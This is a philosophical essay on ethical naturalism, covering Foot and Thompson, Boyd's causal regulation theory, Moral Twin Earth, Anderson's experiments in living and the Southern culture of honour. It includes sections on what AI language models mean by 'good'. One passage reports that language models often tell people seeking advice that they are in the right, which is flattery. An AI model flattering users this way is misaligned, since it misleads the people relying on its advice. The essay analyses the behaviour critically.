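Eckert (2025), who defends Foot and Thompson, lists several standard objections to them, including that their idea of nature is out of date. On a common reading of Darwin, a trait's function is the contribution to reproduction that led natural selection to favour it. William FitzPatrick develops the objection with elephant seals. Bulls are huge and aggressive because the winners of their fights father most of the pups, and they sometimes crush pups while fighting. Natural selection might, for similar reasons, have given humans a readiness to attack strangers, but nobody would conclude that this readiness was a virtue.

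Foot replies that by "function" she means the part something plays in the creature's life now, not the reason it evolved. Thompson adds that we can't even describe an organism without some idea of how its kind lives. When an amoeba divides, it reproduces. A human skin cell divides in much the same way, but this doesn't produce a new human being. To tell which division is reproduction, we have to look beyond the cell to the whole life cycle. Biologists must do this before they can count offspring and explain what selection favoured.

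This is a good defence against the charge of bad biology, but it doesn't solve the ethical problem. A bull that crushes a pup while fighting for mates may be a good elephant seal by Foot's standard as well as Darwin's. If natural goodness has no moral weight in seals, Foot has to explain why it has any in humans.

### A species that characteristically does bad things

Elijah Millgram and others have objected that an accurate natural history of our species would include war, slavery and cruelty, since human history is full of them. Bernard Williams suspected that evolution might have left us with capacities that fit together badly, so that no way of living is likely to suit us entirely. In that case there would be no single account of human flourishing to discover.

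Thompson thinks humanity's bloody history is irrelevant to whether justice belongs to human nature. Nearly every umbrella jelly in history has starved, smashed against a rock or been eaten, and this doesn't refute the expert's account of how the umbrella jelly lives. In the same way, justice could be part of human nature even if most people in most centuries had been unjust.

He is right that counting cases can't refute the claim. But the expert has good reason to treat the eaten eggs as interrupted lives, since the egg's structure makes sense only as the beginning of an adult, and without survivors there would be no species. Raiding doesn't obviously interrupt anything. It takes planning, courage and loyalty, and for some peoples it was a large part of how they lived. Thompson's point is compatible with justice being characteristic of humans and cruelty being a defect, but also with the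 reverse.

Schwartz (2017) argues that people can't construct a comprehensive enough account of human nature to settle moral disputes in Foot's way. An AI could assemble a fuller account, covering more societies than any anthropologist has read about. But it would still have to decide which of the things people do are characteristic of human life and which are signs that something has gone wrong.

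### How reason rescues the view, and at what cost

Most neo-Aristotelians decide this by appealing to reason, as Hursthouse does. Voorhoeve, who interviewed Foot, explains that in her *Natural Goodness*, acting on moral reasons is part of being practically rational. On this view, humans are creatures that act on reasons, and cruelty is a defect because the cruel person reasons badly about what to do.

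In his 1995 essay "Two Sorts of Naturalism", John McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason. The wolf learns that wolves need to hunt together, then wonders why he should join in when he could wait for the others to bring down a deer. More facts about wolves won't answer him, because he already accepts that wolves need to hunt together. McDowell concludes that facts about what a species needs can't justify virtue to someone who doesn't already see reason to be virtuous. He thinks people come to see what they have reason to do through a decent upbringing, which gives them what he calls a second nature.

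Lott draws a similar conclusion in "Moral Virtue as Knowledge of Human Form" (2012). Critics say that science doesn't support the idea that justice is natural and injustice defective. Lott answers that we learn this through practical wisdom rather than science. Practical wisdom is a good person's ability to recognise what matters in a situation and what to do about it.

This protects the view from awkward facts about wars and elephant seals, but for the same reason it makes empirical facts less relevant. If a practically wise person decides what counts as human flourishing, we can't use a survey to prove her wrong, and we need some other way to identify practically wise people. *How to Be an Ethical Naturalist* presents the problem as a dilemma. A naturalist who emphasizes the objective norms of the species fails to show how they could guide someone deciding what to do, and one who emphasizes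 deliberation has trouble showing that the norms are natural.

### Studying humans as we study wolves

Suppose the more biological reading is right, and a good human life is one that goes as human lives characteristically go. An outsider might then be a better investigator than we are, because people have often described human nature in ways that suited them. In 1873, the Boston doctor Edward Clarke warned that serious study would damage young women's reproductive systems. He was making a claim about the human form of life as a member of it, and he was wrong. An alien naturalist with no interest in keeping women out of universities could have tested the claim by comparing the health of women who had studied with that of women who hadn't.

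The Global Flourishing Study shows how much evidence an investigator of this kind could now use. Tyler VanderWeele, Byron Johnson and their colleagues published its first main results in 2025. The polling company Gallup had questioned more than 200,000 adults in 22 countries and territories, and the researchers plan to question the same people once a year for five years. The main measure consists of two questions on each of six topics:

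- happiness and life satisfaction
- physical and mental health
- meaning and purpose
- character and virtue
- close relationships
- financial and material security

People answer on a scale from 0 to 10. When the researchers left out the questions about money, Indonesia had the highest average and Japan the lowest. Across all countries combined, scores were roughly level between ages 18 and 49 and higher among older people.

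Because the study follows the same people over time, an AI could use it to check whether people who become closer to their friends go on to have better health, and whether this happens in Nigeria as well as in Sweden. If it happened in both, that would be decent evidence that humans need friends. The AI could also correct some of the study's weaknesses. Japanese respondents may score lower than Indonesians because their lives are worse, or just because they are more reluctant to give themselves high marks. Researchers can investigate this by asking people in both countries to rate the same fictional lives and comparing their answers.

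The research also has limits unrelated to accuracy. For one of the questions about character, people rate how far they always act to promote good, even in difficult situations. A slave-owner with a clear conscience could have given himself ten out of ten. As in the research on spanking, the researchers also had to decide for themselves what to count as good for people.

The study can't test Foot's claim about promises very directly either. If it showed that dishonest people end up just as healthy and happy as honest ones, that would count against the view that virtue always pays, which Foot held in 1959. By 2001 she could accept such a result, just as she could accept that the free-riding wolf is well fed. Her later claim is about what happens to human life if people in general can't rely on each other, and to test that we would have to compare whole communities.

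Finally, averages don't determine what is good for a species. If half of all adults became lonely, loneliness still wouldn't be part of a good human life, just as the death of eggs isn't part of the umbrella jelly's life cycle, even though most of them die. Someone has to interpret the figures, and Thompson thinks people can do some of this without having studied humans.

### Thompson's argument for knowledge from within

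He argues roughly as follows:

1. To describe something as eating, thinking or in pain is to relate it to a form of life, as the example of cell division suggests.
2. I can know that I am hungry, or that I am taking a camera upstairs to put it away, without observing myself.
3. Hunger, thought and intentional action aren't private peculiarities like a scar. An individual can have them only because its form of life includes the capacity for them.
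4. So by thinking about my own case, I can know that my form of life includes hunger, thought and intentional action. I don't have to observe other people to find this out.
5. So some general knowledge about human beings isn't biological knowledge, and moral knowledge might be another example.

The third step is the most open to question. Some people see letters in colour, and someone who does and has never discussed it might assume that everyone does. She would be right that she sees colours but wrong about human beings in general. Thompson could answer that her experience is only an unusual exercise of the ordinary human capacity for sight. That seems fair, and hunger is certainly a safer case. But the example suggests that we can't always tell from within whether a response is human or just our own.

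This matters more in ethics. In Plato's dialogues, Callicles maintains that an education in justice casts a spell on strong people and cripples them, while his opponents think injustice is what cripples people. Both sides could accept that ethics concerns human nature, and both speak as people who share that nature. Thompson concedes that we can judge which kinds of upbringing are sound only by using practical judgments that our own upbringing produced. He claims only to have provided an opening, "however narrow", for the view that moral knowledge is knowledge of our own form of life.

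### An alien naturalist

Thompson discusses a Martian who studies us through a telescope. The Martian could learn that humans feel pain, think, and act for reasons, and these are the same facts we know from within. In Thompson's phrase, there are two forms of knowledge but not two things known. His argument therefore shows that insiders have a second way of knowing about human life, but not that outsiders can't know about it.

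The Martian runs into difficulty when it tries to tell soundness from defect. Foot-binding crippled millions of Chinese girls over several centuries. The Martian could see that it was an injury, however common, because humans get about by walking and the women could hardly walk. Callicles says that learning justice does the same sort of damage to a person's will. To check this, the Martian would need to know what a human will is supposed to do, which is what Callicles and his opponents disagree about.

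The Martian might also repeat the jellyfish expert's first mistake. Thompson allows that justice might have no place in the lives of some other intelligent species. If Martians were such a species, one could see a woman keep an expensive promise to a dead friend and record it as a malfunction. It might eventually notice how much else in human life depends on such promises and revise its opinion, as the expert did when she found more jellyfish.

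### An AI trained on human writing

Unlike the Martian, an AI language model has no form of life of its own, unless we count it as alive. Thompson holds that only living things think, so he would presumably deny that the model literally thinks, and it couldn't reflect on "my form of life" as he does. A good language model is good in the way a hygrometer is, by doing what its makers built it to do.

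The second difference is more favourable to it. The Martian has only a telescope, while the model has learned from diaries, letters, confessions and arguments in which people describe their lives from within. Thompson often compares a form of life to a language. A linguist has to learn from her informants what they know without observation, but she may become so fluent that they ask her for advice on grammar. A model might become fluent in human reasons in much the same way. (Whether it needs to have felt pain to know how bad pain is arises here as it did for Railton's adviser.)

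Aristotle would probably have doubted this. He thought a young man could be a good mathematician but not practically wise, because practical wisdom takes experience. A model has read about more marriages than anyone alive, but it has no experience of being married. As with kidney stones, researchers could use predictions to test whether this lack of experience leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. They could ask people who have cared for a dying parent what they wish they had known beforehand, then see how well the model and people without that experience predict these unpublished answers.

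If the model did well, it would know a great deal about what human life is like from within, but it would have learned this from people who disagreed. A linguist's informants can't all be wrong about what their words mean, but Thompson accepts that many people lack some of the moral knowledge that belongs to their form of life, as many people lack some of their teeth. The model's training text includes Callicles as well as Socrates, and Clarke as well as the women who proved him wrong. Health records are enough to show that Clarke was mistaken, but the model could reject Callicles only by relying on a sense of justice it had learned from some of these writers and not others.

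## Which natural facts the word "good" picks out

Callicles said it was just for the strong to take what they could from the weak, and Socrates said it wasn't. They disagreed only if they were both talking about the same thing. If each man used "just" for a different property, both could have been right, and no discovery about human nature would have shown otherwise. So a naturalist has to explain what makes a moral word refer to one natural property rather than another. The same question arises for a language model trained on text that uses the word in both ways.

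### Causal regulation

On Boyd's causal regulation account, "good" refers to the property that governs the word's use. Boyd requires processes that tend to bring what people say with the word closer to the truth about that property, so it isn't enough for the property to make people say the word. These processes usually include fairly accurate ways of recognising clear cases, roughly true beliefs that people pass on to each other, and a habit of deferring to experts.

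A parasite causes malaria, but doctors long blamed air from swamps, and the name comes from the Italian for "bad air". They could still recognise typical cases, and they learned that the bark of the cinchona tree cured these fevers and not others. What they said about malaria gradually became truer of this one disease. On Boyd's theory, they had been talking about that disease all along, although none of them could have defined it.

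Boyd thinks his cluster of human goods regulates "good" in the same way, imperfectly but well enough for moral knowledge to grow. He uses this account to answer the open question argument. If "good" refers to whatever regulates its use, we can find out what goodness is partly by studying how people use the word. For example, an AI might read letters, sermons and newspapers from two periods, list the practices that writers called good, and check what effects those practices had.

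| Effect of the practice | Practices called good in 1800 | Practices called good in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Met people's needs | 60% | 80% |
| Made people happy | 58% | 79% |
| Benefited the powerful | 75% | 50% |

Boyd would probably say that people had been learning about goodness. A critic could say that "good" used to refer to what benefits the powerful and now refers to something else. These figures don't show who is right, and they don't separate needs from happiness either. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, take Boyd to mean that exactly one property regulates each moral word. To find out which property regulates "good", the AI would have to look at practices that met people's needs without making them happy, or the reverse, and there may not be many.

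In *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, Brogaard and Slote (2022) discuss a worry about this method that David Brink credits to John G. Bennett. If moral words refer to whatever their first users named with them, historians could settle moral disputes by finding out what that was, without anyone reasoning about right and wrong. Brogaard and Slote answer that Boyd doesn't think anybody consciously named goodness. They add that our biology inclines us to notice what meets our needs, and that what we really need is itself an ethical question. This is a good answer if human needs regulate the use of "good" in every community, but they may not.

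### Moral Twin Earth

In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is just like ours, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a chemical he called XYZ instead of H2O. XYZ looks and tastes the same as H2O, and in 1750 nobody on either planet could have told them apart. Putnam concluded that even then, "water" referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. If an Earthling and a Twin Earthling argued about whether a lake contained water, their disagreement would end once they learned that they were using the word for different chemicals.

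Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted the story in three papers in 1991 and 1992. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" much as we do. They are normally disposed to do what they call right, and they give it special importance when deciding how to act. But different properties regulate how people use the words on each planet. In their example, the use of "right" on Earth depends on what produces the most happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it depends on whether an act passes Kant's test of whether a person could will that everyone act on the same principle.

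Brogaard and Slote illustrate the difference with a dictator who will shoot ten people unless you shoot one of them. You shoot one, and nine live. The Earthling says you did the right thing and the Twin Earthling says you didn't. The argument then runs like this:

1. If Boyd's theory is true, "right" refers on each planet to whatever property regulates its use there.
2. There could be two planets where "right" plays the same part in people's decisions but different properties regulate it.
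3. So if Boyd's theory is true, "right" could refer to different properties on the two planets.
4. In that case the Earthling and the Twin Earthling aren't contradicting each other, and both may be speaking truly.
5. But they clearly are contradicting each other.
6. So Boyd's theory is false.

Horgan and Timmons compare the fourth step to a conversation between citizens of two countries. One says "the national president is a crook" and the other says "the national president is not a crook", and both are right because they mean different presidents. A theory that treats a moral argument this way becomes relativism, which moral realists wanted to avoid.

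The case threatens moral inquiry as well as Boyd's account of language. Scientists on Earth could find out exactly what regulates "right" there, and scientists on Moral Twin Earth could do the same for their word. Neither team would have made a mistake, but somebody facing the dictator still wouldn't know whether to shoot. Brink points out that the two communities could just as well be two countries on Earth. An AI that investigated morality by studying what regulates moral words would then produce a separate answer for each country and would have no grounds for calling either country's standard wrong.

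### How far the replies succeed

Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, defends Boyd's theory as it stands. If the two communities would come to agree by continuing to reason without bias, then the same property probably regulated both words from the start, and the communities had different theories about it. If they wouldn't, at least one community isn't getting closer to the truth about goodness, perhaps because its word has a different function, it started with too many false beliefs, or its methods are unreliable. Väyrynen thinks that in each of these cases it is no longer obvious that the two words refer to the same thing. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) also argues that the original story leaves out too much and loses its force once the details are filled in.

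The first half of this is persuasive, but the second is less so, because people with false beliefs and bad methods can still disagree with us. For example, someone who predicts rain by examining a goat's liver can contradict the weather forecast. And if the communities never agree, Väyrynen's reply doesn't show which one has lost touch with goodness.

Brink instead changed the theory in 2001, proposing that people who make moral judgments intend to pick out whatever properties matter for justifying actions, characters and institutions to one another. The Earthling and the Twin Earthling share that aim, so they can disagree about which properties those are. Brink would determine what regulates someone's moral words by asking how she would use them if her principles and her judgments about cases fitted together perfectly.

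This explains why they seem to be arguing about the same thing. But the Earthling might end up with a coherent set of beliefs about happiness, and the Twin Earthling with an equally coherent Kantian set. Their words would then refer to different properties again. Brogaard and Slote object that, on Brink's account, an act is right exactly when somebody with fully coherent beliefs would think it is, which sounds more like anti-realism. They mention the possible reply that some third thing might explain both why the act is right and why coherent people believe it is. Their beliefs would then match what is right without making it right, as Railton says of Lonnie-Plus's advice. Brink would still have to explain why coherent people are so reliable.

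David Copp replied in 2000 that a good translation doesn't have to preserve reference. If cows on another planet gave a white drink chemically slightly different from our milk, we could still reasonably translate the local word for it as "milk". For similar reasons, we might translate the Twin Earthlings' word as "right". This explains the translation but not the argument about the dictator, which seems to continue even after both sides learn what regulates their words. In *Copping out on moral twin earth*, Horgan and Timmons (2000) answered that Copp's attempt only made the difficulty clearer.

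Copp's position would be stronger if people could disagree without referring to the same property, and Väyrynen notes that philosophers dispute whether they can. Two people who want different things done about the dictator disagree about what to do, even if they have no words in common, but realists wanted a disagreement about the facts.

Janice Dowell argued in 2016 that our reactions to Moral Twin Earth aren't good evidence about meaning. When Putnam asks what "water" refers to, he is asking about our own language, in which we are competent. Horgan and Timmons ask whether a word in an imaginary language means the same as one of ours, and speaking English gives us no special authority about that. Horgan and Timmons defended these intuitions against another critic, Jorn Sonderholm, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. I think Dowell's is the best reply to the argument about language,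 because it removes most of the support for the fifth step. It helps much less with moral inquiry, since the person facing the dictator has the same problem whatever the words mean.

Also in 2016, Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson used David Lewis's idea that some properties are easier to refer to than others because they mark real divisions in the world. A child who has seen only green leaves could in theory use "green" to mean "green until 2050 and blue afterwards", but we don't interpret her that way, because being green is a much less artificial property. If one moral property is similarly easier to refer to than the alternatives, the moral words on both planets could refer to it, even though people on at least one planet often misapply theirs.

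This reply works only if exactly one property stands out, and an AI could usefully investigate whether one does. If it found that Boyd's goods occur together and explain a lot about how societies work, his cluster would be a good candidate. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* accepts that one community's moral words may pick out a more natural property than another's, but maintains that the underlying problem is about action, not reference.

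### What a language model means by "good"

Two companies could create something like Moral Twin Earth by training language models on the same text and then hiring different raters. Suppose one company's raters prefer answers that favor saving the most lives, and the other's prefer answers that forbid using anyone merely as a means. The first model outputs "It was right to shoot the dictator's prisoner," and the second outputs "It was wrong to shoot him." Whether these sentences contradict each other depends on what "right" and "wrong" refer to in each model's output, if they refer to anything.

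Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words may well refer. An ant that happened to trace "Peano" in the sand wouldn't be talking about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. But a person can refer to him even if nearly everything she believes about him is false, because she got the name from people whose use of it leads back to him. The text that models learn from has the same kind of history, so a model might not need eyes or hands to refer to things. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Making AI Intelligible* that philosophers built their theories of reference around human beings, and that we may need more general ones to interpret machines.

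There are at least three possible answers to what a model refers to by "good". It may inherit the word's reference from us, as someone who has only heard about Peano from others can still refer to him. It may refer to whatever earns the raters' approval, since training rewards that. Or its use may mix the two so much that it doesn't refer to either property in particular. Each answer fits some patterns of behaviour better than others.

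| Test | Inherits our reference | Refers to what earns approval | No definite reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New raters approve of a cruel practice | The model still calls it bad and says the raters are wrong | The model starts to call it good | The verdict depends on how the question is worded |
| Evidence shows that a popular treatment harms patients | The model changes its verdict on this treatment and similar ones | The model changes its verdict only if raters would like the change | Some verdicts change, without a clear pattern |
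| Someone asks, "The raters approve, but is it good?" | The model treats this as a real question | The model treats approval as the answer | The model does both |

These results would be suggestive at best. A courtier who praises everything the king does still means good by "good", which is why his praise is flattery. Similarly, a model that always agreed with its raters might be referring to goodness but misjudging what is good. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, reports that language models often tell people who ask for advice that they are in the right instead of pointing out what they did wrong. This is a good reason not to rely on the advice, but it doesn't show that the models use "right" to mean "pleasing". Conversely, a model might treat the last question in the table as a real question only because people do so in its training text.

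Boyd's theory concerns how the use of a word changes over time, which suggests a better test. Researchers could collect 200 cases in which what people need differs from what raters like, and score each new version of a model on them. If the verdicts matched people's needs in 150 cases for the first version but only 60 for the fifth, and matched what raters like in the rest, that would be evidence that raters' approval had come to regulate the model's use of "good". If medical evidence and complaints from users kept bringing the verdicts back towards people's needs, that would be evidence that those needs regulated it.

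*The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* applies Horgan and Timmons's problem to one person instead of two, and a similar problem arises for a single model. Suppose a model calls it wrong to lie to comfort a dying patient, but after further training calls it right. If "wrong" refers to what raters dislike, and the raters have changed, the word may now refer to something else, and the two answers may not conflict. For later versions to correct the moral mistakes of earlier ones, as a developer might hope, the word has to keep the same reference.

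The first answer seems the most plausible for today's models. People read what the models write as ordinary English, quote it to each other and object when it is wrong, so the models' use of "good" is part of a practice that humans still mostly control. But if "good" has different referents in different human communities, or no definite one, then the models can't inherit a single definite referent from us.

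### Searching a "Scientist AI" for moral beliefs

It is hard to learn much about naturalism from a model trained on so many human opinions about right and wrong. Michele Campolo suggested another approach in "Naturalism and AI alignment", a post on the Effective Altruism Forum on 24 April 2021. Developers would build a "Scientist AI", perhaps without emotions or human biases, that uses scientific methods to model the world. After it had learned a good deal, they would search its internal states for moral beliefs.

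Campolo would count something like "pain is bad" as evidence that people can learn moral facts in the same way as scientific ones. If the searchers found nothing moral, or at most a summary of what humans prefer, he thinks this form of naturalism would lose credibility. They could then change the design and repeat the experiment. (Campolo also describes an agent that would act on its findings, which is a separate matter.)

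If the searchers found nothing, Boyd would have two good replies. First, the AI might know all about how health, friendship and independence support each other without having any belief it would express with the word "good", just as a chemist from a dry planet could know all about H2O without knowing that anyone calls it water. Second, Boyd thinks moral inquiry has to start from roughly true moral beliefs, so an AI that started with none might fail even if moral facts existed.

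Finding moral beliefs wouldn't settle the matter either. An AI that studied people would have to represent their belief that pain is bad, but it could do so without sharing that belief, just as an anthropologist can record that a village thinks owls are unlucky without agreeing. The searchers would also need a theory of what the AI's states refer to, so that they could tell a state that means "pain is bad" from one that means "animals avoid pain". Moral Twin Earth calls such a theory into question. Even if the AI did believe that pain is bad, an error theorist could say that the belief was false, and a non-naturalist could say that the AI had reached it by reflection rather than observation.

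Teaching the AI the word "good" after training might be more informative. Researchers would keep moral language out of its training data, show it 20 acts people call good and 20 they call bad, and ask it to sort 1,000 more. They would also teach it a made-up word for an arbitrary collection of acts. If the AI learned "good" from 40 examples but needed thousands for the made-up word, "good" would probably correspond to a division it had already found in the world. That would support Dunaway and McPherson's reply to Moral Twin Earth. But the division might only be between what humans like and dislike. Removing all the moral language would also be difficult, since a word like "dishonest" both describes what somebody did and criticises it.

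### Whether "natural" means the same for an AI

Lu raises a different problem, about the word "natural". The argument is about future AI systems that could work out moral principles for themselves, form intentions based on them and revise them. Lu doesn't think current models can do this. Lu says that for humans, natural facts are about things such as neurons, hormones, beliefs and institutions. For an AI, the basic things are data structures, algorithms and reward signals, and a property is natural only if we can specify it entirely in those terms. Empathy would then be natural for us but not for an AI, and the opposite would be true of a pattern that only a computer can detect. Lu concludes that what counts as natural depends on the "species", and that naturalists must say whether their view is centred on humans, on AI, or on a more abstract idea of nature that covers both.

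This seems to confuse what an inquirer is made of with what it can study. Ornithologists can study feathers without having any. If natural facts are the kind that broadly scientific methods can investigate, then facts about human hormones and about the numbers inside an AI are both natural, whether a human or an AI investigates them.

Lu is more convincing in saying that existing theories are centred on humans. Boyd defines goodness by human needs, and Foot's standard for people comes from the human form of life. If some future AI had needs of its own, we couldn't tell from either account whether it was good to meet them. A naturalist could replace "human needs" with "the needs of anything that has them", but causal regulation makes that change hard to justify, because the needs of AI systems, if they ever have any, have had no influence on how we use the word "good". The needs of animals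 have at least had some influence, since people have been calling it good to feed a hungry dog for thousands of years.

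## Experiment, prediction and agreement in ethics and in science

Even if "good" refers to the same natural property for everybody, people would still need a way to find out what has it. Scientists run experiments, make risky predictions and eventually agree on many questions. People who argue about ethics seem to do much less of this, and a naturalist has to explain why.

### Experiments in living

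A chemist can drop silver in an acid to see whether it dissolves, but many of the trials that would tell us most about human needs would seriously wrong the people in them. For example, a psychologist can't raise a hundred babies without affection to find out whether they need it.

Unlike silver, people also react to research results. If researchers announced that arranged marriages were as happy as other marriages, some readers would choose their partners differently and others would reconsider their own marriages. The next survey would then study a society already influenced by the first.

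The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson probably offers the best reply available to a naturalist, although she calls herself a pragmatist. She thinks people test moral principles by living by them, in what she calls "experiments in living", a phrase from John Stuart Mill. The Prindle Institute explains in an interview with her that she wants moral inquiry to work more like scientific inquiry, with ways of removing bias. Anderson (2015) contends that arguments alone, including appeals to the Golden Rule, did little to overcome the biases that racism and inequality had produced in America.

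Anderson's British case begins with John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace". According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was a devout Christian while he captained slave ships and tortured the people on them without scruple. He later looked back on this with horror, but only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade. Anderson thinks powerful people easily mistake their own interests for what is right until a social movement contests the mistake. The British movement did this with petitions, pamphlets and a boycott of slave-grown sugar. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) adds that resistance by enslaved people helped revive the movement after a conservative backlash. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

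Every society that ended slavery then had to try out some form of free labour. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) treats Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as such experiments. The freed people disputed the terms of their work, and she argues that they won more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them from moral argument alone. The process also corrected some racist beliefs about them.

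Jamaica shows why it matters who interprets the results. After emancipation, many freed Jamaicans left the plantations to farm land of their own, and sugar exports fell sharply. A planter could call the experiment a failure, while a woman who now grew her own food could call it a success. Anderson argues that everyone affected should help design and interpret such experiments. This is partly a point about evidence, because the woman knows things about plantation work that the planter doesn't. That knowledge gives us a reason to listen to her as a witness, but it doesn't show that her freedom counts for as much as his profits.

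An AI could narrow the gap between ethics and laboratory science by finding many more of these unplanned experiments in historical records. It might also simulate social arrangements that nobody has tried. But an AI in 1830 that had learned about freedom mainly from abolitionist pamphlets would probably have predicted that free labour would mean contented workers earning wages on the same plantations. The freed people supplied information that no pamphlet contained. AI could also make the problem of reactions worse. If a hundred million people asked the same system whether to have children, its answer would affect the outcome it was trying to predict.

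### Looking for a moral discovery

In 1610 Galileo reported seeing moons circling Jupiter. Most astronomers believed that everything in the heavens circled the Earth, and within a few years they had to accept that some things didn't. On the blog The Dance of Reason, philosophers including McCormick, Bellon and Corner discussed whether ethics has ever had a discovery like this.

David Corner's candidate for a moral discovery is that slavery is wrong. He points out that Aristotle, Aquinas and Locke all denied this, and that no journal today would be likely to publish a defence of slavery. The claim is a strong candidate for a moral truth but a weaker one for a discovery, because Roman lawyers had already called slavery contrary to nature, and slaves would have known what was wrong with it without hearing it from abolitionists.

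Scientists also often make the same discovery independently, as Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection. According to 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown finds only one lasting movement against slavery in history, which suggests that the movement depended heavily on chance. A realist can reply that modern science arguably began only once too, and that this is no reason to doubt its findings.

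Another member of the group, Randy Mayes, suggests diminishing marginal utility, the principle that an extra £100 does more for a poor person than for a rich one. This is a fact about people, and it gives utilitarians a reason to favour redistribution. But someone who thinks people are entitled to whatever they have earned can accept the fact without favouring redistribution.

Mayes doubts that human equality was ever a hidden fact. He argues that nobody can be obliged to do what they are incapable of, so moral facts can't exist until people are capable of accepting them. A realist should reject this, since it would mean that slavery wasn't wrong in any society too prejudiced to see that it was. Mayes also overlooks the slaves, who were capable of seeing that slavery was wrong.

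A better parallel to a surprising prediction comes from Jeremy Bentham. In an essay written in about 1785, when English courts could still hang men for having sex with each other, he applied his principle that we should judge acts by the happiness and suffering they cause, and found no good reason to punish these men. He didn't dare publish the essay. Most people in Britain now agree with him, and few of them got the idea from reading him.

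The evidence that seems to confirm Bentham's principle is a later change of opinion, and Lenman suspects that nearly any such change looks like progress to the people who have made it. The principle also has implications that opinion hasn't moved towards, such as that officials should sometimes frame an innocent man to prevent a riot.

An AI could make the comparison fairer. It could take each moral theory as its defenders stated it in 1800, list the verdicts that contradicted common opinion at the time, and count how many of them people later accepted. Suppose people accepted 60 of 100 unpopular verdicts from one theory and 15 of 100 from another. The first theory would be much better at predicting opinion. We would need an independent reason to think that opinion was moving towards the truth before we could treat that as evidence that the theory is true.

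A commenter on the blog also points out that a scientific result can win acceptance even if it contradicts everybody's intuitions, because other people can repeat the measurement, whereas in ethics a conflict with intuition is often the main reason for rejecting a claim. If an AI said that keeping pets is wrong, most people would take this as evidence that something had gone wrong with the AI. Better instruments help when the surprising claim is about what people or animals need, as with the tests of babies' stress hormones, but no instrument shows whether those needs outweigh other considerations.

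### The argument from disagreement

Philosophers have argued from moral disagreement against moral facts since antiquity. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, gives a standard version, which runs roughly like this:

1. If there are moral facts that people can discover by careful inquiry, then people who inquire should gradually come to agree.
2. People have been inquiring for a very long time, and they still disagree widely and persistently.
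3. So either there are no moral facts to discover, or our methods are unreliable at discovering them.

Naturalists can't comfortably accept either conclusion, because they hold that we discover moral facts by methods that produce agreement elsewhere. Non-naturalists may have more ways to respond. Enoch argues in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism* that moral disagreement doesn't undermine moral realism.

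Boyd and Brink reply that most of the disagreement doesn't support the argument because it isn't radical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls a disagreement radical if it would persist even in the best circumstances human inquirers could hope for. For example, people argue about the death penalty partly because they disagree about whether it deters murder, and employers may oppose a minimum wage because they would have to pay it. Brink adds that most people have never tried to work out their moral beliefs systematically. Derek Parfit similarly thought it too early to give up on agreement, because philosophers have been doing ethics without religion for only a short time.

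Realists can also accept, as Boyd does, that some moral questions have no definite answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if moral facts are very complicated natural facts, people could go on disagreeing about them as they do about hard questions in science. These explanations are all reasonable, but there are so many that a realist could explain away almost any dispute, so it is important to find a real case where they might fail.

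### Insults and the culture of honour

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias chose as their example a difference between white men in the American South and North. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argue that the South has a culture of honour, in which a man who ignores an insult loses standing. Many early Southern settlers came from herding regions on the fringes of Britain, where the law was weak and livestock was easy to steal, so a reputation for violent revenge helped herders protect their animals.

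In one experiment, Nisbett and Cohen sent employers letters from an invented job applicant. In some letters he admitted killing a man who had boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée, and in others he admitted stealing a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief.

*Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) reports three laboratory experiments with white male students at the University of Michigan. A man working for the researchers bumped into some of the students in a narrow corridor and swore at them, while other students walked down it undisturbed. The first row of this table comes from the first experiment, with 83 students, and the other rows come from the second, with 173.

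| | Southerners, not insulted | Southerners, insulted | Northerners, not insulted | Northerners, insulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a violent or threatening ending to a story about a man who tries to kiss someone else's fiancée | 20% | 75% | 55% | 41% |
| Average rise in cortisol, a stress hormone | 42% | 79% | 39% | 33% |
| Average rise in testosterone | 4% | 12% | 4% | 6% |

In the third experiment, with 148 students, a man six foot three and 250 pounds then walked straight towards the student where there was room for only one of them. Southerners usually stepped aside when he was 108 inches away, but those who had just been insulted waited until he was at 37 inches. The insult made little difference to northerners.

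Insulted southerners weren't, however, more likely to see anger in photographs of faces, to expect a fight in an ambiguous story, or to volunteer for stronger electric shocks. Because the experiments used so many measures, some of the weaker positive results, including the hormone results, could be due to chance. The students also came from well-off families, and the southerners had chosen to study in the North, though Cohen and colleagues think this would have made the regional difference smaller.

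None of the laboratory results is a moral judgment, since a man's testosterone may rise while he thinks it would be wrong to hit anyone. The letters and some national surveys come closer to recording moral judgments. In the surveys, white southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" in response to various affronts.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, Doris and his co-authors try the realists' explanations of moral disagreement on this case. Self-interest doesn't seem to explain it, because the employers had nothing to gain from being kind to a stranger in Michigan. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain it either, since both sides presumably agree that the man in the bar insulted the applicant. Doris and his co-authors know of no evidence that southerners are less rational, and they tentatively conclude that the disagreement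 might well survive in ideal conditions.

Critics doubt that this is a disagreement about what is permissible. Fitzpatrick reports that Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, suggest southerners may just be more willing to forgive. The warmest reply from the South supports this reading. The employer called the killing an unfortunate incident that shouldn't be held against the applicant, which is more like excusing it than approving of it.

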